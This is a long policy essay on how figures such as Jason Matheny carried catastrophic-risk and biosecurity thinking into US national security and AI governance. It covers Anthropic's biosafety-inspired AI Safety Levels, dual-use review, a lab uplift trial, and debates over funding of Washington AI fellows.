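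Matheny directed IARPA from 2015 to 2018. An interview by Eaves (2017) for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists lists biotechnology, cyber technology and AI as the three areas of defence technology that worried him most. IARPA had recently increased its spending on biotechnology research. The increase fits his interests, though the intelligence agencies had their own reasons to learn about foreign biological weapons.

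His clearest change at IARPA was to the questions it asked before funding research. Agencies like IARPA use a standard list, the Heilmeier questions, which cover what a project would do, what is new about it, its risks and cost, and how to tell whether it is succeeding. Under Matheny, IARPA added questions about what would happen if the technology spread. It asked how long a rival country, or a terrorist group with Al Qaeda's resources, would need to turn the technology into a weapon, and whether the United States would regret having developed it. It also asked whether researchers could build defences first, or design the technology to be harder to steal and copy.

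These questions closely resemble a biosecurity norm, the review of dual-use research before it begins. Matheny applied them to technology in general, so he may have carried the habit from biosecurity into intelligence research. But he explained the questions mainly in terms of how rivals respond to each other's weapons and how often secrets leak, which sounds more like Marshall's field than like laboratory safety. He thought it prudent to assume at least a 10 percent chance that someone would steal even a highly classified technology. IARPA also weighed the benefits and drawbacks of secrecy for each programme, and often found that the drawbacks were greater.

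Years before the Biden administration, Matheny had a say in federal AI policy beyond IARPA's budget. He co-led the National AI R&D Strategic Plan that the White House released in 2016, according to CSET's *Jason Matheny*. He also sat on the White House Select Committee on AI, created in 2018, and that same year Congress appointed him to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. In the 2017 talk he said that IARPA had also led White House groups on the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology. He shared these positions with others, so it is hard to say how much of the 2016 plan came from him.

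### CSET and the Biden White House

Matheny became the founding director of the think tank CSET in 2019. He could decide whom to hire, and Open Philanthropy gave him unusual freedom over what they studied. RAND's profile describes CSET's purpose as averting risk from AI and other emerging technologies, but its work went beyond catastrophic risks. For example, Matheny testified to the House Budget Committee about AI and the workforce.

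Matheny moved to the White House in March 2021 and stayed until June 2022. Dille reported for MeriTalk that Matheny received three titles at once: deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security, NSC coordinator for technology and national security, and deputy director for national security at OSTP.

While there, he hired Buchanan, who had directed CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity. The Washington Examiner obtained the hiring documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reported on them in April 2026. They show that Matheny brought Buchanan in on an IPA assignment and asked him to help develop the administration's AI policy.

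The newspaper reports that some people consider the arrangement a conflict of interest because CSET's main funder, Open Philanthropy, got most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, who invested in Anthropic's first funding round. That round raised $124 million in early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan entered the White House. Buchanan later helped restrict exports of the most advanced chips to China, and the news site Semafor called him one of the policy's key architects. In 2025 Anthropic asked the Trump administration to keep the export controls.

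Buchanan replied that he had spent his career trying to make sure the United States, rather than China, led in AI, and that the technology was safe. He had taken leave from his Georgetown professorship and, he said, "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules". He also pointed out that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

The documents show who hired Buchanan and how the government paid for him. The rest of the charge depends on timing and shared interests. Anthropic's letter came after the export controls, so it shows that the company liked the policy but is weak evidence of why the government adopted it. The controls were meant to slow China's progress in AI, an aim that appealed to many people with no financial stake in Anthropic.

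Republicans such as Senator Cruz worried about appearances, and so did Moskovitz. In 2025 he moved his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

The chip policy also makes it harder to argue that movers brought AI-risk framing into the White House, because people might support export controls either out of worry about catastrophic AI or only to keep the United States ahead. In defending the policy, Buchanan gives American leadership at least as much weight as safety.

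### Jeff Alstott's mixture of competition and risk

Alstott has a doctorate in complex networks, the mathematics of systems with many connected parts. He managed research at IARPA on AI, biosecurity, analytic methods and forecasting, according to SCAI's *Jeff Alstott* (2025), a biography from a Singapore conference on AI. He then became Director for Technology and National Security at the NSC and Assistant Director for Technology Competition and Risks at OSTP. Matheny also had responsibilities at both offices. Aspen Security Forum's *Jeff Alstott* gives the NSC title but calls him a member of the intelligence community, so he may have been on loan to the NSC.

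Alstott's portfolio at IARPA had included both AI and biosecurity, so he had experience in both fields when he moved to the White House.

At RAND, Alstott became founding director of the Technology and Security Policy Center. Schneider, in *How Facts Matter for Tech Policymaking*, calls him "the fairy godfather of D.C. AI policy". Alstott told Schneider that the centre had between 50 and 100 people, depending on how you count, and summed up its mission as "beat China and don't die".

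The example he chose had more to do with China. The United States hosted about 75 percent of the world's computing power for frontier AI, and he feared an electricity shortage would push new chips abroad. He put RAND's energy researchers together with people who understood AI computing. They spent about a year listing the steps a president could take and ranking them by how many gigawatts each would add to the grid. Some of the most useful involved loosening regulations so that existing power stations could produce more. The project would help American companies build more AI, so it can't count as an attempt to slow the technology down.

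Alstott's centre also prepared its staff to move into government. RAND does classified work, so young analysts there can get security clearances, which Alstott told Schneider would prepare them well for later jobs at the Defense Department or an intelligence agency. He also tried to have his staff answer questions six months to six years before policymakers asked them. If he succeeded, his analysts would already have a view of an AI problem when officials began to think about it, even if none of them had joined the government.

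### What changed at RAND

RAND (2022) announced on 7 June 2022 that Matheny would become its president and chief executive on 5 July. The trustees chose him from more than 200 candidates. He still held the post in May 2026, when RAND (2026) quoted him on a new appointment. He has stayed at RAND far longer than he did at CSET or the White House.

In his first summer he named technological catastrophe as one of several priorities, alongside competition between democracies and autocracies and the declining role of facts in American politics. His example of a dangerous technology was still a virus, which he estimated cost $100,000 to make from scratch, while a vaccine cost more than $1 billion to develop. He hoped people would remember him for reducing the risk of human extinction, even by a tiny fraction of a percent.

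Schneider reports in *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future* that RAND had nearly 2,000 employees and more than $350 million in annual revenue after Matheny's first year. Its chief executive cannot tell all its employees to study catastrophes, because most researchers choose their own projects and government sponsors decide which questions to pay for. Matheny said that RAND often told sponsors they were asking the wrong question, and persuaded them to change the framing perhaps a third of the time. This gives a think tank some power over how the officials paying for its work see a problem.

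By 2023, Matheny said, RAND had at least as much unrestricted funding in dollars as CSET or the early RAND, though this funding made up a smaller share of its budget. He credited foundations and some unusually ambitious work for the Office of Net Assessment, Marshall's old office. Fellows in a new technology and security policy program could use about 80 percent of their time as they liked and had to spend the rest on analysis for policymakers.

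Matheny told Schneider that hiring and promotion were among the most important decisions a leader makes, and quoted the Washington saying that "personnel is policy". He wanted people who were kind as well as brilliant. For some jobs dealing with long-term problems, RAND's interviewers also asked candidates about compassion towards future generations. This could help RAND pick people who already cared about the distant future, a central concern of much thinking about human extinction. By hiring this way, a leader who changes institutions can bring in a set of priorities without having to persuade existing staff.

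Matheny said that many of RAND's AI and biosecurity staff already shared his sense of urgency. He compared them with the RAND researchers of the early Cold War, some of whom turned down a pension because they expected to die in a nuclear attack before they retired.

RAND has since brought its work on AI and biological threats closer together. The RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology builds on Alstott's centre and the Meselson Center, which worked on biological threats. RAND's leadership page, *Staff*, lists a head of AI security and a head of biorisk under one founding director, Sella Nevo. Guerra, who was previously at OSTP and CAISI, is also among the leaders.

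The center belongs to the Global and Emerging Risks division, described in RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026). The division covers AI, biotechnology, climate change and strategic competition, and it runs a forecasting initiative, so one part of RAND now covers all of Matheny's main interests at IARPA. Putting forecasting and biosecurity beside AI in a division concerned with threats to civilisation looks a lot like the list of subjects he gave at Harvard in 2017, although forecasting and biosecurity are established fields that RAND might have taken up under someone else.

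### A few months on Anthropic's trust

Matheny briefly had a formal role in overseeing a frontier lab, though he never worked for one. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* names him as one of the first five members of the trust, a body with no financial stake in the company. Its purpose is to balance shareholders' interests against those of everyone else. It can elect and remove some of the company's directors, and Anthropic said the trust would elect a majority within four years. The trust could use this power to make sure that managers tested future models for catastrophic risks instead of rushing them to market.

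Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. It wanted people with strong character and a deep understanding of AI's risks and benefits, so it selected Matheny partly because of views he already held. Trustees served one-year terms and could ask for company information. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes this right as broad but notes that Anthropic could withhold some material. The company had also promised to share its safety evaluation results with the trust.

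Matheny was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust by October 2023 and stepped down that December. Anthropic said he left to avoid any conflict of interest with RAND's policy work, which had included advice on President Biden's executive order on AI that autumn. A reader quoted the company's statement in a comment on Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024).

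The date matters because outdated accounts listed him as a member of the trust long after he had left. A Senate letter of September 2024 called him a current member, and a list of Anthropic's leaders by Pasricha (2025) for The Information, last updated in November 2025, still included him.

During those months, Matheny ran a research institute that advised the government on AI, and he could also request information from Anthropic, a company that the resulting policies would affect. This was a potential conflict of interest, and he seems to have recognised it. There is much less reason to think that he changed how Anthropic tested its models. The first director whom the company publicly described as the trust's appointee, the software executive Jay Kreps, joined the board in 2024, after Matheny had left.

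Stein-Perlman doubted that the trust had much power, because Anthropic had not published the trust's full agreement and a large enough majority of shareholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent. Two years later, according to another comment on the post, the trust's appointees briefly made up a majority of the board. By then Neil Buddy Shah, the trust's original chair, was the only one of the first five trustees who remained.

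Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and another of the first trustees, left in April 2024 to head AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. His move is a better example than Matheny's of someone going from helping to govern an AI company to working directly on AI risk in government.

### Two ways to read the career

Matheny arguably helped move biosecurity thinking into AI. He was worried about engineered viruses years before he had any say over AI research, and he had worked at a biosecurity centre. At IARPA he added questions that made people consider how any technology could be misused before they built it. While he led RAND, it merged its biological and AI security work in one centre. But IARPA is a government agency and RAND is a think tank, and nothing in his public record connects him with a particular safety rule at an AI company. His time on Anthropic's trust was too short to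 make such a connection likely.

More evidence supports the idea that Matheny brought catastrophic-risk thinking into government. He had been at the Future of Humanity Institute before IARPA, and said he joined the government partly to fund work by people like Bostrom. He controlled research money and helped write a national AI plan. He also encouraged effective altruists to take government jobs, and chose Buchanan for one himself. A person with this kind of authority could change what officials fund and worry about.

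However, Marshall was concerned about biotechnology before he met Matheny, and the intelligence agencies already knew about biological weapons. The policy most closely associated with Buchanan restricted China's access to chips, and Alstott's favourite example was about supplying American AI with electricity. The three men may have brought a concern about catastrophe to the White House, but they also either brought a concern about China or found one already there that suited them.

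Matheny's most distinctive contribution was probably to treat AI accidents, from inside an intelligence agency, as the same kind of problem as engineered pandemics. He was saying this publicly by 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT came out, so he can't have been reacting to what chatbots could do.

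## The view that movers brought biosecurity norms into AI

People who hold this view note that biologists had spent decades deciding which experiments needed extra precautions and which results were too dangerous to publish in full. When chatbots began to answer questions about pathogens, AI companies faced similar decisions and had few rules of their own. So, on this view, they hired or consulted people who had already worked on the problem, such as Sandbrink, who advised Google DeepMind, and Gopal, who did research with Anthropic.

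An undated OpenAI job notice, *Product Policy Biosecurity Policy Manager*, is the best evidence that a company set out to borrow rules from biology. OpenAI wanted someone with at least seven years' experience, or equivalent depth, in fields such as biosecurity, biosafety and biodefense. The manager would help decide who could use OpenAI's more capable biological systems, partly by judging the institutions that users worked for. OpenAI also wanted candidates to understand how those institutions govern sensitive research.

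Biological risk has also become a standard part of AI safety policy. Every safety framework frontier labs had published by July 2025 mentioned it, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Anthropic called this striking because large language models are general-purpose and few people would expect biology to be a priority.

People who think the movers were influential would say that biosecurity experts made biological attacks a concern at AI companies. Anthropic instead said it was concerned because a biological attack could spread far beyond its target, and because synthetic DNA and laboratory equipment had become cheaper and easier to get. A shared worry about biology is therefore weak evidence that movers brought a norm into AI. A company rule that closely resembled a particular rule in biology, and that someone with a biosecurity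 background had worked on, would be stronger evidence.

### Graded containment

The clearest resemblance is to the biosafety levels that microbiology laboratories follow. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) set out a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), "modeled loosely after the US government's biosafety level (BSL) standards".

ASL-1 was for models that obviously posed no risk of catastrophe, such as one that only played chess. Anthropic put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2. Models at this level showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to help an attacker much. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4 but promised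 to do so before training an ASL-3 model.

Each level kept the precautions of the level below and added more. Containment measures were meant to keep a model from being stolen or escaping, and deployment measures governed how customers and staff used it. If a model was about to need stronger containment measures than those in place, Anthropic promised to pause training until it had them.

A developer can't be sure what a model can do before training it, whereas a microbiologist usually knows what is in a sample before opening it. Anthropic therefore planned to test models during training, after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power training would have needed without better techniques. It designed the tests to give early warning, aiming for a safety margin of about sixfold so that training could continue safely during testing.

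Anthropic named several people and groups who had helped with its responsible scaling policy and presented none of them as biosecurity experts. The general idea for such a policy came from Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a group that tested whether AI models could act on their own. The security measures drew on a forthcoming RAND report by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav of the company Pattern Labs, and others about protecting AI models from theft.

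The policy mentions biosecurity experts but doesn't name them, and it mostly describes work they would do in the future. Anthropic said that it would consult "world-class biosecurity experts" about which biological threats to test for. This is fair evidence that such experts helped define what a dangerous model could do, but much weaker evidence that one of them suggested the levels. Biosafety levels are well known outside biology, and Anthropic linked to Wikipedia for readers who wanted to know more about them.

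### Review of dual-use research

In biology, dual-use research of concern is work that someone could directly misapply to threaten public health and safety. American policy lists seven categories, including research that makes a pathogen spread more easily or makes a vaccine less effective. Scientists and officials use these categories to decide which projects need closer oversight, and sometimes which results to share. The closest counterpart in AI is testing a model for dangerous abilities before release.

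Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) made the fullest argument for carrying this practice over, in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*. Five of the seven authors, including Inglesby and Cicero, were at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The other two were chemical engineers at Carnegie Mellon University who had helped write a paper on using language models to run chemical research autonomously.

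They first complained that AI testers were asking the wrong question. In two small studies from 2023 and early 2024, people posing as attackers planned a biological attack with or without a language model, and the model made no statistically significant difference. Pannu and colleagues pointed out that an attacker also needs equipment, time and practical skill, so even a competent plan may fail. Asking about "bioweapons planning" also leaves out accidents, and the question is hard to apply to AI systems that design proteins or genomes and don't write plans.

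They wanted testers to check whether a model substantially simplifies, speeds up or enables work that could cause a pandemic in people, or something comparable in animals, plants or the environment. The user's intentions wouldn't matter. They gave these dangers priority because there may be little chance to stop an outbreak once it starts. They argued that testing for every possible biological misdeed would be impossibly broad and would hold back science and public-health preparedness too much.

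Pannu and colleagues also advised testers to look for dangerous abilities rather than work through lists of dangerous pathogens. Lists are easy to follow and still useful for controlling access to whole organisms. But biologists increasingly combine parts of different organisms, so a list can miss a new danger and create a false sense of security. The seven categories of dual-use research describe what an experiment does to a pathogen, so the paper could translate each into things an AI model might do. For example, the category for research that defeats vaccines became the ability to design viruses that escape immunity.

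Finally, they wanted developers to decide in advance how much danger they would accept and what they would do if a model exceeded that limit. Pannu and colleagues checked twelve developers in March 2024 and found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published detailed methods and specific thresholds. Six had published nothing about biological testing. Anthropic's threshold for consulting experts included a rise of more than 25 percent in non-experts' accuracy on weapons-related questions, compared with using Google alone.

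An idea from David Relman, one of the fifteen movers, reached AI testing through a published report rather than a job change. In rejecting pathogen lists, the paper relies partly on a 2006 National Academies report from a panel he co-chaired many years before he joined the White House pandemic office.

Governments were also extending dual-use review to AI. In May 2024 OSTP issued a new policy on dangerous pathogen research and recommended oversight of computer models that could help design new biological agents. Guerra advised OSTP on biosecurity, but her public biographies give no dates for the post, so it is unclear from them whether she worked on the policy.

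The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a nonprofit partnership of researchers, proposed something closer to laboratory review. Its *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024) advised the US AI Safety Institute to identify which kinds of biological model had the greatest potential for misuse. If researchers wanted public money to build such a model, a panel of AI researchers and biosecurity experts could review the proposal and recommend tests or safeguards, as dual-use review does for experiments. This would apply only to publicly funded projects, though, and most frontier labs don't need a government grant.

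Biosecurity experts supplied AI testers with arguments from dual-use review. Because they did so mostly in papers and official consultations, which are open to anyone, the case that people who changed fields influenced AI testing is weak.

### Restraint and access for vetted users

Biologists have long argued about how much detail to publish. In 2022, Pannu, Sandbrink, Relman and two colleagues wrote about the risks of detailed laboratory protocols in "Protocols and risks: when less is more" (*Nature Protocols*). Sandbrink and Relman are both movers. Sandbrink later worked on AI, so at least one person had publicly worked on this norm before taking his expertise into a new field. His biography doesn't describe his advice to Google DeepMind.

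AI companies similarly limit what they publish about their tests. In 2023 Anthropic decided not to publish its first systematic work on biological threats, and planned to share what it safely could with companies facing the same decisions. OpenAI also kept the tasks in its early biological tests private. EBRC supported such limits because detailed results could show people how to get around a model's safeguards.

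Outsiders can't check whether a secret test is any good. Pannu and colleagues suggested a private, secure system through which developers could share their tests with one another and with governments.

Restraint also applies to the models themselves. In its 2023 policy, for example, Anthropic wrote that it might let a small group of vetted researchers at organisations with strong security use biological abilities that were helpful for cancer research but potentially harmful. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, trusted users can get exemptions from the classifiers, or automatic filters, that block dangerous biological content for everyone else.

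OpenAI went further in May 2026, when *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced a programme for people who work on defences against disease. OpenAI pays for approved developers to use GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences research model, and helps them launch what they build. Universities, nonprofits, companies and government-affiliated teams anywhere in the world can apply if their work has a clear public benefit. OpenAI also opened the model to selected American and allied government bodies with approved public health or biodefense missions.

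Fourth Eon Biosecurity, one of the first participants, develops synthesis screening based on what a DNA sequence would do, to catch designs that match no known pathogen. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is studying how the model could help scientists choose candidates for medical countermeasures. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use the model to screen modified enzymes. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, also has access.

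Vetting users in this way looks a lot like a biosecurity norm, because access depends on a person's institution and purpose as well as on the question they ask. OpenAI's job notice describes the same approach in more detail, including rechecking users after approval. But the programme is also meant to speed up biological research, on the theory that defenders should get powerful tools before attackers do. OpenAI has therefore changed the norm it borrowed, since restraint in publishing slows the spread of knowledge to everyone. The company hasn't said publicly who designed the vetting.

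Biologists don't agree about restraint. When Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of molecules, it kept the model on its own servers and limited users to ten submissions a day. Many academics objected that this prevented proper peer review and went against open science. According to EBRC, DeepMind responded by releasing code for non-commercial use and letting academics apply for the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what a model does.

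The developers of Evo, a model that generates genetic sequences, tried to make it safer by training it without the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. They also published the weights, and within weeks other researchers had trained the model further using data on such viruses. Pannu and colleagues concluded that the precaution had done little to reduce the risk.

EBRC's members thought that controlling access to public research data was probably not feasible, because it would require a large cultural change among scientists around the world. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can restrict access to it much more easily than a university biologist can restrict access to research data. If movers did bring restraint into AI, they brought a norm that their own field follows unevenly. The companies they brought it to had better means of enforcing it, and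 had commercial reasons to keep their models private anyway.

### Comparing people with and without the tool

A proper test of uplift, like the Los Alamos pilot, needs a control group without the AI model. Medicine has tested drugs this way for decades, so the norm is less specific to biosecurity than graded containment or dual-use review. AI companies still adopted it for biological threats. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic suggested taking people with about as much expertise as real attackers, giving the model to only some of them, and measuring the difference in success between the two groups.

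Anthropic later did this with written plans, giving participants up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Some could use Claude without its safeguards, while the rest had only the internet. Biodefense experts graded the plans. According to Anthropic, people with Claude 4 models scored much higher than the control group and made far fewer critical mistakes.

But planning is easier than laboratory work. In a 2024 pilot with eight people doing basic laboratory tasks, Anthropic found no sign of uplift, and the people with only the internet did surprisingly well. It then helped fund a much larger trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, together with Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit.

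*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the results of a randomized trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers gave 77 of them access to AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and gave the other 76 the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers.

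For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked in a laboratory in Massachusetts on five tasks that stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of the tasks made up the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a stand-in virus that carried a gene for a fluorescent protein. The researchers gave participants goals and safety training but no instructions for the experiments. Participants had to choose materials from an inventory that included items they didn't need.

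Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that was not statistically significant. People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8 percent compared with 55.3 percent), but this difference fell just short of significance. They also tended to get further through each task, even when they didn't finish.

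After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. Plausible values ranged from about a quarter less likely to 2.6 times as likely. The trial couldn't settle whether AI helped because so few people completed the core sequence. The researchers had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to complete it. At the actual success rates, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

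The control group was still well worth having, because it showed that more than half of the novices without AI learned to grow human cells, compared with more than two-thirds of those with AI. Without it, a company could have reported only the second figure, which would have sounded alarming. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

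The trial also shows that good results on written tests and plans don't necessarily lead to good results in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often couldn't tell when a model was wrong. In the DNA task, for example, the models frequently gave participants incorrect sequences and materials, errors that an expert might have noticed.

The result applies to models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate, since both the models and people's skill in using them will improve. Anthropic (2026) complained that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

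Biosecurity experts contributed to the trial in several ways, none of which required them to take a job at an AI company. An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security commented on the design, considered the ethical risks of publishing and authorised publication, so the study included both dual-use review and caution about sharing information. Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum each had one representative on the board. The researchers also chose the AI models partly by their scores on a virology test that SecureBio had designed.

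### How well biosafety levels fit AI

Of the four norms, graded containment has attracted the most obvious objection. A biosafety laboratory keeps a physical agent in a room, but a model's weights are a computer file, which a thief can copy and run on any sufficiently powerful computers. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that someone with a stolen model could almost certainly remove the safeguards it learned in training, for less than 1 percent of the original training cost.

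AI companies also sell access to their models, whereas a laboratory that works with Ebola doesn't supply the virus to customers. Biosafety levels therefore offer a template for storing dangerous AI but little guidance on letting millions of people use it, and Anthropic had to devise its deployment measures separately.

Anthropic itself also noted that the highest biosafety levels cover specific pathogens that already exist, while the higher ASLs were for systems nobody had built. The company compared writing the policy to "building the airplane while flying it".

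A microbiologist can look up the usual biosafety level for a known pathogen, but Anthropic had no comparable reference for a new model. This became a serious problem. By 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biological tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that it was high. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity" and said the laboratory trial had not resolved it.

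The company later gave up much of the original scheme. In October 2024 it stopped assigning levels to models and used the term only for sets of precautions. In March 2025 it dropped the promise to define each new level in advance, because it had found that dangerous abilities don't naturally fall into discrete levels. Anthropic still describes the precautions on its existing models as ASLs, but it considers a fixed list of precautions for future models "overly rigid".

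Anthropic now prefers to ask how a developer should argue that its systems are safe. This approach is closer to a safety case, a structured argument that engineers use in industries such as nuclear power, than to a biosafety manual. The company also no longer promises to meet its full recommendations for the industry regardless of what competitors do. This is a large departure from laboratory practice, where a lab working with Ebola must take proper precautions even if its rivals don't.

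Defenders of the borrowing can reply that Anthropic described it as "loosely" done from the start. The company took the principle that precautions should match the danger and be ready in advance, and it reinterpreted containment as protection against theft. It also acted on the principle, taking precautions before anyone had proved the danger, as a cautious biologist would. In May 2025, before the laboratory trial had begun, it activated its ASL-3 precautions for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help novices develop weapons.

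Anthropic says these precautions were affordable and pushed it to develop better classifiers for dangerous biological content. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, says such frameworks provided a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

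The reply is more convincing about the principle than about the people. Anthropic took its main security measures from specialists in protecting computer systems, and it hasn't named anyone who brought the idea of biosafety levels to the company. Ideas also soon moved from AI companies to biologists. By December 2024, the biologists at EBRC were recommending that the US government study the danger thresholds AI companies had developed for chatbots and consider similar ones for the AI models biologists use.

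## The view that movers brought AI-risk framing into national security

Critics of the movers think they brought the ideas of people who feared an AI catastrophe into Congress, the White House and the security departments. The critics can make their strongest case without accusing anyone of bad faith. Open Philanthropy, which had long worried that AI might threaten human survival, paid to launch CSET. Matheny went from CSET to the White House, where he hired a colleague to work on AI policy, and then to RAND, which Open Philanthropy also funded. At RAND, Alstott drafted plans for regulating AI. Meanwhile, Open Philanthropy was paying for AI experts to work for senators who were writing AI bills.

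On this account, the threat of biological weapons made warnings about AI persuasive. A senator or defence official might dismiss the idea of an AI system escaping human control, but preventing terrorists from releasing a pathogen was already part of the government's job.

The argument combines three claims: that the network existed, that it changed policy, and that it did so for its donors' gain. Critics often treat evidence for one as evidence for the others. For example, Lazzaro (2023), summarising a Politico investigation for Fortune, wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". The investigation had good evidence of who paid whom and where people worked, but much less of what they changed.

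### Fellows in Congress and the agencies

In the Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. They held their fellowships through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had largely created in 2022. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million that year for what became Horizon's first group of fellows.

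Some of the fellows worked for senators who were influential on AI policy. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had three main lieutenants on AI legislation: Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licences for advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments, on two congressional committees, and at RAND and CSET.

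The fellows' work there is less clear. Young's spokesperson said the senator's biosecurity fellow had little to do with AI policy and was mostly helping with his work on a biotechnology commission. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which includes some provisions on AI research. Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior staff, while Blumenthal's office wouldn't say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan. But Open Philanthropy listed drafting legislation among the fellows' tasks, and at least two fellows attended a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023.

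Horizon's executive director, Remco Zwetsloot, told Bordelon that the fellowship did not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct fellows to particular congressional offices. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said the organization had played no active role in choosing, training or placing the fellows.

This reply is less convincing in light of an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy invited applications from people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks" and the possible long-term effects of technology. Open Philanthropy also said the programme valued ideological diversity and didn't expect applicants to hold any particular worldview. Horizon may never have tested anyone's beliefs, but a notice like this would have attracted people who already worried about catastrophes, much as Anthropic's advertisement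 for concerned biologists probably did.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that congressional fellows shouldn't work on issues where their funder has policy interests. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of who was backing the fellows. Zwetsloot and Levine pointed out that TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also fund fellows in Congress. Horizon's arrangement was therefore not unusual, but that doesn't address Stretton's objection, which would apply to any funder with an interest in the outcome.

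Both sides blamed Washington's shortage of technical staff for the network's growth. Zwetsloot said that government offices should ideally have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists couldn't overpower them, and hoped that fellowships like Horizon's would become unnecessary. Gregory Allen, a former Defense Department official, told a Senate subcommittee hearing in September 2023 that the government was short of experts in both AI and biosecurity (Senate Homeland Security Committee, *Advanced Technology*, 2023). He said his old office, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, was allowed 100 staff, but the military sometimes sent it people with no background in AI and had no course to train them.

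Senator Mitt Romney told the same hearing that he understood about half of the witnesses' recommendations, and that even this might be an overstatement. An office in that position needs outside experts but has little means of checking what they say. The shortage therefore helps justify Horizon's work, but it also makes the critics' worry more serious.

The critics also had a network, though a weaker one. In late September 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen and other groups held a briefing on Capitol Hill about AI and civil rights. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought Open Philanthropy's network was far better funded and organised than theirs. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, feared that Congress would deal with AI only once before losing interest. But he had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights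 in 2022, so people with other concerns about AI had also shaped policy from inside the Biden administration.

The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* extended the critics' case to the US AI Safety Institute and Paul Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee who joined it in 2024. Christiano was clearly worried about AI before he moved into government. The article said he predicted a "50/50" chance of AI wiping out humanity, but in a post it quoted, the estimate applied only once AI reaches human-level intelligence. He joined to work on this risk, so the institute probably hired him for his views as well as his technical record.

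### The money for CSET and RAND

Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records a grant of $55 million over five years from January 2019. Bordelon reported another $42 million in 2021. Open Philanthropy also lists $8 million for general support while Matheny led the centre, and this may be part of the $42 million.

CSET had at least one other funder. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records a $2 million grant in November 2019 for CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity. Buchanan, the best-known CSET mover after Matheny, directed that project before he went to the White House.

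The published figures for RAND are more confusing. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* describes a $5.5 million gift in April 2023 for a technology policy training programme and a research fund. Bordelon reported a further $10 million for biosecurity in May, but Open Philanthropy gives the amount as $14 million. The gift may have grown after he wrote, or he may have had an early figure. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists a further $10.5 million in October.

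These three gifts total $30 million, about twice the figure critics usually cite. Politico's total of more than $15 million combined the April gift with the lower biosecurity figure. Senator Cruz later cited $16 million, which matches the April and October gifts for AI combined and leaves out biosecurity.

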